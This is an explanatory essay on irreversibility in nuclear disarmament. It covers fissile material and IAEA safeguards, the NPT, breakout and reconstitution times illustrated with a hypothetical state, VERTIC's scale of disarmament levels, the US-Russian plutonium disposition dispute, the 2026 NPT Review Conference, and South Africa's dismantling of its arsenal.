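# Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament and the Persistence of Latent Capability

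## What a nuclear weapon requires and what a state can give up

South Africa dismantled its own bombs, Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, and Libya surrendered a programme that had not yet produced a weapon. All three still had trained people, and sometimes material or equipment, so none became like a country that had never worked on nuclear weapons. Specialists therefore treat the irreversibility of disarmament as a matter of degree, which depends on how costly, slow and detectable a reversal would be. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) prefer to call states "unarmed" rather than "disarmed", because a government with the will and the resources can always build the weapons again.

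How easily a state can rearm depends on what it gave up. A nuclear force needs fissile material, a weapon design and the means to fabricate it, delivery vehicles such as missiles or aircraft, and people working in institutions that coordinate the effort. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, count three components rather than four, since they group plants and personnel together. But the two need separate treatment because demolishing a workshop does not erase what a physicist remembers.

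### Fissile material

Fissile material is the scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon. Its atoms split when neutrons of any speed strike them, and enough of it in one place can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Weapons use highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, neither of which can be mined in usable form.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Enrichment raises that share, today mostly with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that gradually separate the slightly lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Reactor fuel usually needs a few per cent of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear activity, classes uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards, and weapons-grade uranium is roughly 90% uranium-235. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium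 to any of these levels, so a plant that a state built for fuel can also serve a weapons programme.

Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until it is separated chemically, a step called reprocessing. A state with a reactor but no reprocessing plant therefore has plutonium it cannot use in a weapon.

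Sagan (2010) argues in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that many attempts to count the states able to build a bomb went wrong because they overlooked the difficulty of getting fissile material. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how, and added that this mattered if they also had the material. Others repeated the number without this condition. Political scientists made a similar mistake when they used data on steel, chemicals and car factories to estimate nuclear capability. One such dataset ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before North Korea's first test.

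Past programmes show how hard it is to make fissile material. Sagan reproduces figures that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, compiled in 2005. Of 18 countries interested in centrifuge enrichment, seven produced more than gram quantities, and they took 14 years on average to reach significant output. Of 19 interested in reprocessing, 13 succeeded, and they took about ten years on average. Sagan is rightly wary of these averages, because they combine rich industrial states with poor ones and export controls have tightened since the early programmes.

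The IAEA plans its inspections using a unit called the significant quantity. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The glossary also gives estimates of how long it takes to turn each form of material into finished metal components.

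| Starting material | One significant quantity | Time to metal components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

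These times are for a state that already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes, and has finished the non-nuclear parts. A state starting with less would take longer. The times do not include final assembly.

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that this is neither a critical mass nor the minimum a bomb needs, though people often misread it as the minimum. Moore also notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, which it can hardly afford, so the 8 kg figure reflects the agency's budget as well as technical judgement.

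A state can give up fissile material more completely than any other part of a nuclear force. It can ship the material abroad, burn it in a reactor, or dilute highly enriched uranium until it is fit only for fuel. Inspectors can weigh and seal whatever stays. Waiting for the material to decay would not help, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of about 700 million. The enrichment and reprocessing plants matter as much as the stock, since a state that hands over its material but keeps the plants can make more.

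### Design, delivery and people

A weapons programme also needs a worked-out design, workshops that shape the metal into a warhead's fissile core (the "pit"), and a site where technicians join the core to the non-nuclear parts. A government can demolish or convert these buildings, and inspectors can visit to confirm that it did. Inspectors would find it harder to rule out a replacement, because a machine shop is much smaller and more ordinary than an enrichment plant. The government can easily destroy drawings and computer files, but nobody can prove that no copies remain.

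Long-range missiles are among the simplest components to eliminate, because the United States and Russia have decades of practice in destroying them under each other's inspection. But Mayhew and colleagues note that almost every delivery vehicle today can also carry conventional weapons. A state that gives up its warheads will not scrap its air force, so in most cases something capable of carrying a bomb will remain, and confidence in disarmament has to rest on the other components.

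The remaining requirement is people and their institutions. A government can close a laboratory quickly, but Mayhew and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to eliminate the knowledge behind a weapons programme, especially because the science is old. A state cannot ship expertise abroad or put it under seal, and can only let it decay as specialists retire and take with them their tacit knowledge, the skill gained through practice that documents do not fully convey.

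### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards

The main legal limit here is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The treaty text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five members that qualify are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

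Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get them, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and no article forbids civilian enrichment or reprocessing. A state can therefore comply with the treaty and own plants that produce fissile material, the hardest part of a weapon for other states to obtain.

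Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they find. This worked well for declared sites but poorly for secret ones, as the IAEA learned when undeclared material and activities came to light in some states with such agreements. In 1997 the agency adopted a model "additional protocol", under which states supply more information and allow wider access, so that inspectors can judge whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

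Safeguards coverage is broad but uneven. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that at the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. A state can have both and still lack the IAEA's strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. By June 2026, the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026). The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only at selected facilities and, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, may withdraw material from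 them.

Inspectors cannot physically stop anyone. Safeguards may deter a government by creating a risk of early detection, but that risk depends on inspectors having access. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, because it had been unable to inspect war-damaged sites, according to an Associated Press report in Dawn, *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026).

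Article X also lets a member withdraw if the member itself decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council and explain its reasons. The article does not require it to return technology it acquired as a member.

North Korea, the only member to have announced its withdrawal, did not accept even the three-month notice period. In January 2003 it claimed to have already served nearly all of it, based on an earlier announcement that it had suspended in 1993. The IAEA's Board of Governors responded by declaring it in further non-compliance and reporting it to the Security Council, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts. Iran was still a member when its parliament put withdrawal on the agenda in October 2026, according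 to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. The following month, a senior lawmaker called withdrawal a national demand in Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Leaving the treaty would remove the legal promise not to build a weapon. It would not change the physical means of building one, and would not by itself mean that a state was doing so.

### Latent capability and how long a return takes

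Latent capability, or nuclear latency, consists of the materials, facilities and skills that a state without nuclear weapons could use to build them. A state can have it by accident, as a by-product of a nuclear power industry. Hedging means deliberately keeping this capability as an option without deciding to build weapons. Outsiders can count centrifuges, but they have to infer the motive, and there may not be a settled one. Sagan takes up the political scientist Itty Abraham's suggestion that some governments are more ambivalent than ambiguous, because their leaders have not made up their minds.

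Public debate often confuses breakout time with reconstitution time. Breakout time is the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. Reconstitution time runs from a state's decision to rearm until it has a usable weapon. For a state that has never had one, the equivalent period runs from the decision to arm until it has its first usable weapon.

An imaginary state, Marland, once had a few warheads. It dismantled them, tore down the workshops and let the design team disperse, but kept a centrifuge plant, under safeguards, and a stock of low-enriched uranium for its reactors. On 1 January its government secretly decides to rearm. Most of the work of producing highly enriched uranium was already done when the reactor fuel was enriched, so by the start of March the plant has produced highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Marland's breakout time is two months.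 But it still has to rebuild the workshops, make the metal parts, produce and test the non-nuclear components, and fit the weapon to an aircraft. It has a usable weapon at the end of December, so its reconstitution time is a year.

The difference matters to anyone hoping to intervene. In January and February, the work takes place at a plant that inspectors know. From March onwards, Marland can move the material by lorry and do the remaining work in any suitable building, so other governments may have ten months left to intervene without knowing where the work is happening. Breakout is also shorter here than the NPT's notice period, so Marland could announce its withdrawal on 1 January and have the material before its membership ended.

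A short breakout time does not by itself show how close a state is to a bomb, because breakout and reconstitution times depend differently on what the state kept. If Marland had scrapped the centrifuges and shipped out the fuel, breakout would take years and reconstitution at least as long, because a weapon requires fissile material. If it had instead hidden a working shop with tested non-nuclear parts, breakout would still take two months, but it could have a weapon by about the end of March, based on the IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks for converting uranium compounds.

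Real estimates are much less tidy than Marland's. Sagan reviews a 1977 study by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, which estimated one year for an advanced state that already had fissile material, four for a state with a reactor but no separated material, and six or more for a state starting from nothing. In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues were more cautious, estimating that even a state with a prototype enrichment plant would need about four years to build its first weapon. Both teams relied on American experience, which Sagan thinks could mislead in either direction, because another government may be less competent than the Americans were or may skip the careful testing they insisted on. He doubts that any general measure of latency is possible. Any single figure for a real country is therefore suspect, but it is usually still useful to know whether a weapon would take weeks or years.

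Four questions apply to each state that has given up nuclear weapons or stopped short of them: what it gave up, what remained, how long a return would take, and who would notice in time to act. Marland gave up its warheads and workshops. A centrifuge plant, a stock of fuel and some scattered experts remained. It could have the material in two months and a weapon in a year. The IAEA's inspectors would notice in time for a response, provided that they still had access in January and that some government was prepared to act on what they reported.

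## The principle of irreversibility in nuclear disarmament

In 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that nuclear disarmament should be irreversible, but they have never agreed on a definition of irreversibility. A government can therefore claim to have met the standard whether it scraps its centrifuge plant or keeps it, as Marland did.

### From missile treaties to the NPT

The principle began with missiles and bombers. In the last years of the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators wrote detailed procedures for destroying delivery vehicles into the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START (1991), so that neither side could quietly return a retired missile to service. START also let a country convert a nuclear bomber to conventional missions. According to Cliff and colleagues, the country then had to base the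 aircraft away from nuclear bombers and nuclear storage sites, and alter it so that it looked different and could not carry nuclear weapons. No treaty between the two countries has required either of them to dismantle any warheads.

The United States and Russia next extended the idea to fissile material, setting up a joint working group on safeguards, transparency and irreversibility in 1994. As Mayhew and colleagues recount, the two governments took irreversibility to mean that no material declared excess to military needs was going into new weapons. A government could meet this modest standard by leaving its surplus plutonium in storage.

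Wilton Park (2023), a British government agency that hosts policy meetings, notes that the word "irreversibility" does not appear in the NPT. The principle entered the treaty's politics through its review conferences, which members usually hold every five years. The 2000 conference adopted thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament, the fifth of which was for irreversibility "to apply to nuclear disarmament, nuclear and other related arms control and reduction measures". In 2010 members adopted a 64-point action plan, whose second point commits them to irreversibility, verifiability and transparency in carrying out their treaty obligations. The conferences decide by consensus, and those of 2005, 2015 and 2022 did not reach it, although the 2015 and 2022 drafts repeated the 2010 commitment.

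### A scale of cost and difficulty

After the 2010 conference, Switzerland commissioned two studies of what the members had committed themselves to. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute covered the political and legal side, and VERTIC, a London institute that works on treaty verification, covered the technical side. Most later work starts from the VERTIC report, written by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo.

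Cliff and colleagues began with the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines something irreversible as that which "cannot be undone, repealed, or annulled". No disarmament could meet that definition. A government can change its mind, the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons will remain after the weapons are gone, and more countries are starting to depend on nuclear power, which needs much of the same science and industry. They think the definition has also done some harm, because it led analysts either to dismiss irreversible disarmament as impossible or to use the phrase without saying what it meant.

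Their alternative comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote about damage to the environment and public health. Sunstein asked what it would cost to reverse an effect, rather than whether it could be reversed. Applied to disarmament, this gives a scale that ranges from steps that deal only with the explosive devices, which a state can undo easily, to the removal of a country's whole nuclear industry. The main practical benefit is predictability. If other governments can estimate how long a state would need to rebuild a given number of weapons, they can plan accordingly.

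A state's place on the scale depends mainly on five things: how many intact pits it has, how much weapons-usable material it holds in other forms, whether it can produce more material and shape it into pits, whether it has somewhere to assemble warheads, and whether it has reliable means of delivery. These factors interact, so none has a fixed weight. Demolishing a pit workshop hardly affects a state with hundreds of pits in storage, but it is a serious setback for one that has plenty of plutonium and no pits. Similarly, closing an enrichment plant achieves little while a large stock of highly enriched uranium remains.

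Cliff and colleagues then describe five end states, each of which includes the steps before it.

| Level | What the state adds | What it could still draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismantles all warheads and stops producing fissile material for weapons | Intact pits, stocks of material and every plant |
| 2 | Destroys the pits | Other weapons-usable material and every plant |
| 3 | Destroys all highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and accepts monitoring of all nuclear facilities | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, under inspection |
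| 4 | Eliminates enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civilian ones | Reactors, and the plutonium inside spent fuel |
| 5 | Eliminates all nuclear facilities, including reactors | Its specialists and its general industry |

Country A is a hypothetical advanced state, invented to test the levels, with 129 warheads, a military enrichment plant and a civilian one that supplies its power station. At level one it dismantles the warheads, which meets the minimum definition of disarmament but leaves 129 pits in storage, ready for reuse. Closing the military enrichment plant makes less difference than it seems to, because the civilian plant uses the same process. Country A eliminates the pits at level two and the remaining stocks at level three, when inspectors also monitor whatever is left. At level four it closes both enrichment plants and the reprocessing plant, so it must get its reactor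 fuel elsewhere, perhaps from a multilateral supplier. At level five it gives up nuclear power.

The largest gap is between levels three and four. Marland was at level three, two months away from having the material for a weapon. At level four, it would have had to build an enrichment plant first. Level four is also more awkward politically, because a former nuclear power would have to accept a restriction that the NPT does not impose on countries that never had the bomb.

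The levels describe where a state ends up, and the state can take the steps in a different order. Cliff and colleagues imagine a government that gives up its last weapon and is replaced a year later by one that wants the weapons back. The new government would find most of the stocks and plants still there if the old one had left them until last, but it would have little to restart if the old one had closed the plants years earlier and destroyed material as it dismantled the warheads. They therefore recommend doing the slow work on stocks and plants first.

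Pit-stuffing is a quicker measure that disables the warheads themselves. Most modern designs use a hollow pit with a thin tube through which tritium gas enters. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy researcher whose proposal Cliff and colleagues describe, suggested pushing steel wire down the tube until it fills the hollow with a tangle. The explosives can then no longer compress the pit enough for a chain reaction. To repair the weapon, technicians would have to dismantle it, cut the pit open, remove the wire and remake the pit. Bunn thought a country could disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks, and inspectors could confirm it with a gamma-ray image of a small patch of each pit, which would reveal little about the design. But a state with a pit workshop could still undo it, so pit-stuffing suits warheads that are waiting for dismantlement.

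### Why verification cannot prevent a return

Diplomats usually mention irreversibility and verification together, as the 2010 action plan does, but Cliff and colleagues want to separate them. The prospect of detection may deter a government from rearming if it expects a penalty. If deterrence fails, inspectors cannot stop the work, and the remaining obstacle is the need to replace what the state destroyed earlier. A shortage of plutonium, for example, slows rearmament even without inspections.

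Irreversibility and verification are distinct but closely connected in practice. Destroying plants lengthens the time a state would need to rearm, and inspection determines how much of that time other governments can use to respond. A state that needs five years to rearm may have all five without interference if nobody inspects it. If rearming takes only two weeks, the state could finish before other governments agree on a response, even with inspectors present.

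Inspection can also help a government that is sincere about disarming gain credibility abroad. Cliff and colleagues cite South Africa, which invited the IAEA to confirm that it had destroyed its small arsenal.

### Whether the word names a fiction

Christopher Ford, who headed the US State Department's non-proliferation bureau from 2018 to 2021, objects that "irreversibility" is a fiction. Few specialists dispute that a determined state can always rebuild its arsenal. At the 2026 Review Conference, 39 states acknowledged this in Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*. They treated only the elimination of a particular weapon as absolutely irreversible, since a state's capacity to make others never falls to zero.

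Ford's objection applies to the dictionary sense of irreversibility, which VERTIC had already abandoned, but not to the scale, where the differences of degree are large enough to matter. Country A could rearm from either level one or level four. At level one its technicians could start reassembling warheads at once, while at level four they would have to wait until the country had rebuilt its weapons industry.

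The word "irreversible" can mislead when used loosely. The disablement work at North Korea's Yongbyon site, for example, was designed to delay a restart by about a year, which is too short a delay to call irreversible. "Hard to reverse" would be a more honest term, but "irreversible" is now in too many diplomatic texts to remove.

If irreversibility comes in degrees, governments have to decide how much of it they want and what burdens they will accept to get it. Mayhew and colleagues, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), treat this as a trade-off between confidence and feasibility. They examine the political, legal and technical requirements of VERTIC's end states and the steps between them, from removing warheads from missiles to destroying every enrichment and reprocessing plant. The measures that give the most confidence also need the most intrusive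 inspection and cost the most.

At one end of that range, taking warheads off missiles is easy to arrange, but VERTIC estimates that a state could put them back within hours or days. At the other end, destroying all enrichment and reprocessing plants would give other states much more confidence, but only a government prepared to lose a lawful civilian industry would agree to it. Mayhew and colleagues therefore look for a "sufficient" degree of irreversibility, and governments would have to agree on what is sufficient. They also think states have to maintain disarmament long after the last weapon is gone. Inspections have to continue, governments have to be willing to act on what inspectors find, and, perhaps hardest of all, the international situation has to stay calm enough that no state wants the weapons back.

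The VCDNP team also consulted a representative group of NPT members, because the final arrangements will be a political decision whatever experts advise. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the principle is uncontroversial among the members, but neither the members nor the experts share a definition. The 39 states at the 2026 conference defined it broadly, as a spectrum of legal, economic, social, political and technical measures that together make rebuilding "as difficult as possible". They also said that disarmament becomes significantly more irreversible when a legally binding duty to eliminate all nuclear weapons supports it. The effect of such a duty is harder to assess than that of demolishing a plant, since a state can leave a treaty much faster than it can rebuild an enrichment industry.

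### Diluting uranium and disposing of plutonium

Uranium is much easier than plutonium to put beyond weapons use because a plant can dilute it with less enriched uranium. Mixing one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, at 90% uranium-235, with about 26 kg of natural uranium gives 27 kg at 4%, which is ordinary reactor fuel. One IAEA significant quantity would become roughly 750 kg of fuel. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so no simple chemical process will separate them again, and the state would need an enrichment plant. If it still has one, as Marland did, much of the benefit of dilution disappears.

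The United States and Russia used this method on a very large scale. Under a 1993 purchase agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it as fuel for American power stations. It made the last delivery in 2013.

Plutonium cannot be treated in the same way. Adding other plutonium isotopes does not help much, because nearly every mixture can be used in a weapon. Neither does adding uranium, because they are different elements and a chemical plant can separate them far more easily than centrifuges can separate isotopes.

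The US National Academy of Sciences, whose work Cliff and colleagues summarise, therefore set a more modest goal, the "spent fuel standard". Surplus weapons plutonium should become at least as hard to recover as the plutonium in used fuel from civilian power reactors. The Academy saw little security benefit in going further while the much larger civilian stock remained. It preferred either burning the plutonium in reactors, for instance in a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides called mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, or melting it into glass with highly radioactive waste. It also considered burying plutonium in deep boreholes, which thieves would find almost impossible to reach. The state that controlled the site could still recover the plutonium, so burial did less than the other two methods to stop that state from returning it to weapons.

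### The quarrel over burying plutonium

This technical distinction led to a diplomatic dispute. Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, equal to 4,250 IAEA significant quantities. A 2010 amendment gave Russia more freedom to burn its share in fast-neutron reactors, while the United States planned to make MOX fuel. The American programme proved expensive, and in 2016 the United States turned to a cheaper method, "dilute and dispose", which meant mixing the plutonium with inert material and burying it in a deep repository in New Mexico.

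President Putin objected publicly in April 2016 that the United States could dig the plutonium up, purify it and put it back into weapons, according to *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. Russia suspended the agreement in October. It officially cited "unfriendly actions" by the United States, but the panel thinks the unilateral change of method was largely the cause.

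Russia was right that diluting plutonium with inert material leaves its isotopes unchanged, whereas using it in a reactor changes the isotopic mixture and leaves the remaining plutonium in intensely radioactive spent fuel. Dilution shares this weakness with borehole disposal, as the Academy had found. But the reactor method is not irreversible either, since a state with a reprocessing plant can recover plutonium from spent fuel. The two governments were disagreeing about how difficult recovery would be, and they had no agreed way to compare recovery from a sealed repository with recovery from spent fuel in a storage pond.

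The dispute also mattered less to the size of future arsenals than either side implied. Bunn told a US congressional subcommittee that disposing of plutonium would contribute seriously to irreversibility only if both countries disposed of far more than 34 tonnes each. Without those 34 tonnes, each would still have enough plutonium for thousands of weapons, so a US government that wanted more warheads would have no reason to start by excavating a repository.

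Russia abandoned the agreement in October 2025, when its parliament voted to denounce it and Putin signed the law on the 27th, according to the text in IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). By then the official explanation had little to do with disposal methods. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov cited American sanctions and NATO's expansion, as reported in TRT World's *Russia dumps plutonium disposition agreement with US*.

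TRT World also states that the agreement entered into force in 2011. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) disputes this and is more convincing. President Medvedev signed a ratification law that year, but the law was to take effect ten days after its official publication, and Russia never published it. If IPFM is right, the two countries spent 25 years on an agreement that was never legally in force.

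In his 2016 decree suspending the agreement, Putin ordered that the plutonium covered by the agreement not be used in weapons or for any other military purpose. The 2025 law does not revoke the decree, so the panel believes the order still applies, though its legal status is unclear. The order is close to the 1994 meaning of irreversibility, and it is very weak because another decree could cancel it in a day and Russia is no longer obliged to provide the United States with any of the agreement's transparency measures.

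In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to dilute and dispose, the method that caused the dispute, except where the government has legal obligations to South Carolina (US Department of Energy, *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel*). The Department of Energy then offered 19.7 tonnes of surplus plutonium to companies developing advanced reactors. It has not ruled out sending some of it back for dilution (IPFM, *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry*, 2025).

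In late May 2026 the department chose five companies for advanced negotiations. The negotiations were not final when Nilsen (2026) reported on them for CNN in early June, in *Letting private companies use Cold War-era plutonium could set a dangerous precedent*. Senator Ed Markey objected that burying the plutonium would cost $29 billion less, and that using it commercially would end five decades of the United States avoiding such use and opposing the spread of plutonium separation technology. The department answered that it would transfer nothing until the companies had met all federal safeguards.

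Burning this plutonium in reactors, which is roughly what Russia wanted in 2016, would make it harder to return to weapons than sending it to New Mexico. But before it is burned, private companies would be handling separated plutonium, the form easiest to steal or divert. A step that makes one country's disarmament harder to reverse can also increase the risk that someone else gets the material.

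### The 2026 Review Conference

Diplomatic support for the principle grew while the plutonium agreement collapsed. Norway and the United Kingdom submitted a working paper on irreversibility to the previous review conference. Wilton Park then held four meetings of officials and experts between 2022 and 2025, and its report on the 2024 meeting gives the short-term goal as a working paper for 2026. Only Austria, Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom joined the first joint statement, which appears in the UK government's *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*. Norway read out the 2025 version on behalf of about 30 states and the 2026 version on behalf of 39. The United Kingdom is the only nuclear-weapon state among the 39, even though they say the discussion should concentrate on what nuclear-weapon states do.

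The 39 asked the conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, to reaffirm irreversibility, verifiability and transparency. They also asked it to encourage members to exchange information on how they apply irreversibility, to set aside time to discuss the subject before the next conference, and to help developing countries take part. They added that countries need not agree on what irreversibility means before they start to disarm, presumably so that no nuclear-armed government could use the unfinished debate as a reason to wait.

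A group of states also submitted a working paper on the principle, which UNODA lists under 21 May, the day before the conference closed. On the same day, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated the third revision of his draft outcome. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that Viet had cut the operative paragraphs from 93 in the previous version to 45 and deleted every reference to US-Russian arms control, including New START, the last treaty to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. American diplomats had argued throughout the conference that the US-Russian framework was no longer relevant. The draft also contained a new proposal for members to question each of the five nuclear-weapon states in turn about its national report at each review conference, which would have given them a regular opportunity to ask how hard its reductions were to undo.

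The conference adopted none of it. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reports that Viet produced a fourth version but decided not to put it to the members. They had disagreed over issues including Iran's nuclear programme and the conflict in the Middle East. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes Viet calling a third successive failure "disastrous for this regime". The 2010 action plan, with its undefined commitment to irreversibility, is still the last text on the subject that all the members have agreed on.

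## South Africa: an arsenal built and dismantled by the same state

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them all up. It had completed six and started a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Its scientists had carried out every stage themselves, from enriching the uranium to assembling the devices, which gave the country a complete weapons industry. De Klerk's government dismantled most of that industry but kept the enriched uranium.

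### Building the arsenal

The programme grew out of secret research into nuclear explosions for large civil projects, which the minister of mines approved in 1971. The United States was also pursuing the idea. Accounts differ on when the purpose became military. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) dates the change to 1974, as de Klerk had done earlier in 1993. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, dates it to 1977. Stumpf's date reflects better on the AEC, whose predecessor ran the project until Armscor, the state arms company, took over in 1979.

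Stumpf attributes the programme's military turn to South Africa's growing isolation. Portugal left Angola and Mozambique in the mid-1970s, Cuba sent troops to Angola, eventually 50,000 of them, and foreign governments restricted arms sales because of apartheid. In 1976 the United States also stopped supplying fuel for the SAFARI research reactor, which was already under IAEA safeguards, and kept South Africa's advance payment for five years. Stumpf thinks this pressure backfired because Washington lost the little influence it had over the programme.

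In 1978 the government approved a strategy with three phases. In the first, the only one it ever used, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If an invasion threatened, it would privately tell a power such as the United States, hoping to prompt an intervention. If that failed, it would reveal its weapons publicly, perhaps by detonating one underground.

Armscor built gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to form a mass large enough to explode. The design wastes uranium, and each device used about 55 kg of it, but it is simple enough for builders to trust without a nuclear test. The programme was also cheap. Stumpf puts its total cost at less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, count about 1,000 staff over the programme's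 lifetime and 400 at its height.

Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the programme for the IAEA, doubts that the weapons had any military use. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), he argues that a few bombs would have achieved little against troops scattered over open savannah. The armed forces seemed reluctant to take the programme on, and nobody had specified what explosive yield they needed. In about 1982 a dummy test exposed a serious safety defect, and by Kelley's account Armscor delivered no usable weapon until 1988, although the war in Angola was going badly. The IAEA attributes the delay to rigorous safety and security testing, and dates the first fully qualified weapon to August 1987. On either account, South Africa had a working arsenal for only two or three years before it began dismantling it.

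### Why de Klerk gave it up

The external threat receded just before de Klerk took office in September 1989. South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed a peace agreement in December 1988, Cuban troops began to leave, Namibia moved towards independence, and Soviet power was collapsing in eastern Europe. Stumpf concludes that the weapons were no longer needed and could even be a liability.

De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. According to Barletta and Ellington, he told senior advisers in September 1989 that this would require dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear programme. Officials had discussed joining the NPT throughout the 1980s but thought membership would gain them nothing while apartheid lasted. Once de Klerk had decided on political reform, giving up the bomb offered a benefit it had not offered his predecessors.

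A less flattering explanation is that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the black-majority government likely to follow it. The timing fits, since the dismantling took place during the transition to democracy. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, also notes that destroying the technical documents prevented any later government from recreating the arsenal without repeating much of the research. But that effect is weak evidence of motive, because anyone disarming thoroughly would destroy the drawings, and the IAEA itself asked South Africa to destroy those that were left. The outgoing government also left its successor the highly enriched uranium, which is much harder to replace than drawings for a simple weapon. If its main aim had been to deny the African National Congress a bomb, it would have done better to dilute the uranium or sell it abroad.

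The evidence is therefore stronger for the changed threat and the wish to end isolation, and these two reasons reinforce each other. Fear of a successor government may have made the decision to disarm easier for some officials, but the other two reasons are enough to explain it.

Stumpf traces the change of course further back, to September 1985, when President P. W. Botha limited the programme to seven weapons. This is less convincing, because Botha was confirming a target that a government committee had recommended in 1979, and Armscor's managers were evidently not preparing to close down. In 1985 Armscor obtained money to develop implosion weapons, which use explosives to compress the uranium and need less of it, and it built a new laboratory for them between 1986 and 1988. It also planned to replace the seven weapons with better ones by 2000.

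### Dismantling in secret

In November 1989 de Klerk approved dismantlement in principle, and production of weapons uranium stopped. The Y plant, the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba that had made all the uranium for the weapons, closed on 1 February 1990. On 26 February de Klerk ordered Armscor in writing to take apart the weapons, melt down the uranium and return it to the AEC. According to South African History Online, he set the end of September 1991 as the target.

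Workers began dismantling the high-enrichment end of the Y plant immediately, but dismantlement of the weapons did not begin until July 1990 because Stumpf's committee first had to write safety and security procedures. De Klerk chose to dismantle one complete weapon at a time, so South Africa kept a deterrent until the last one was gone. Destroying half of every weapon first and then the other halves would have been quicker and would have disabled the whole arsenal early on. Wynand Mouton, the retired physicist whom de Klerk appointed to audit the process, thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to the decision.

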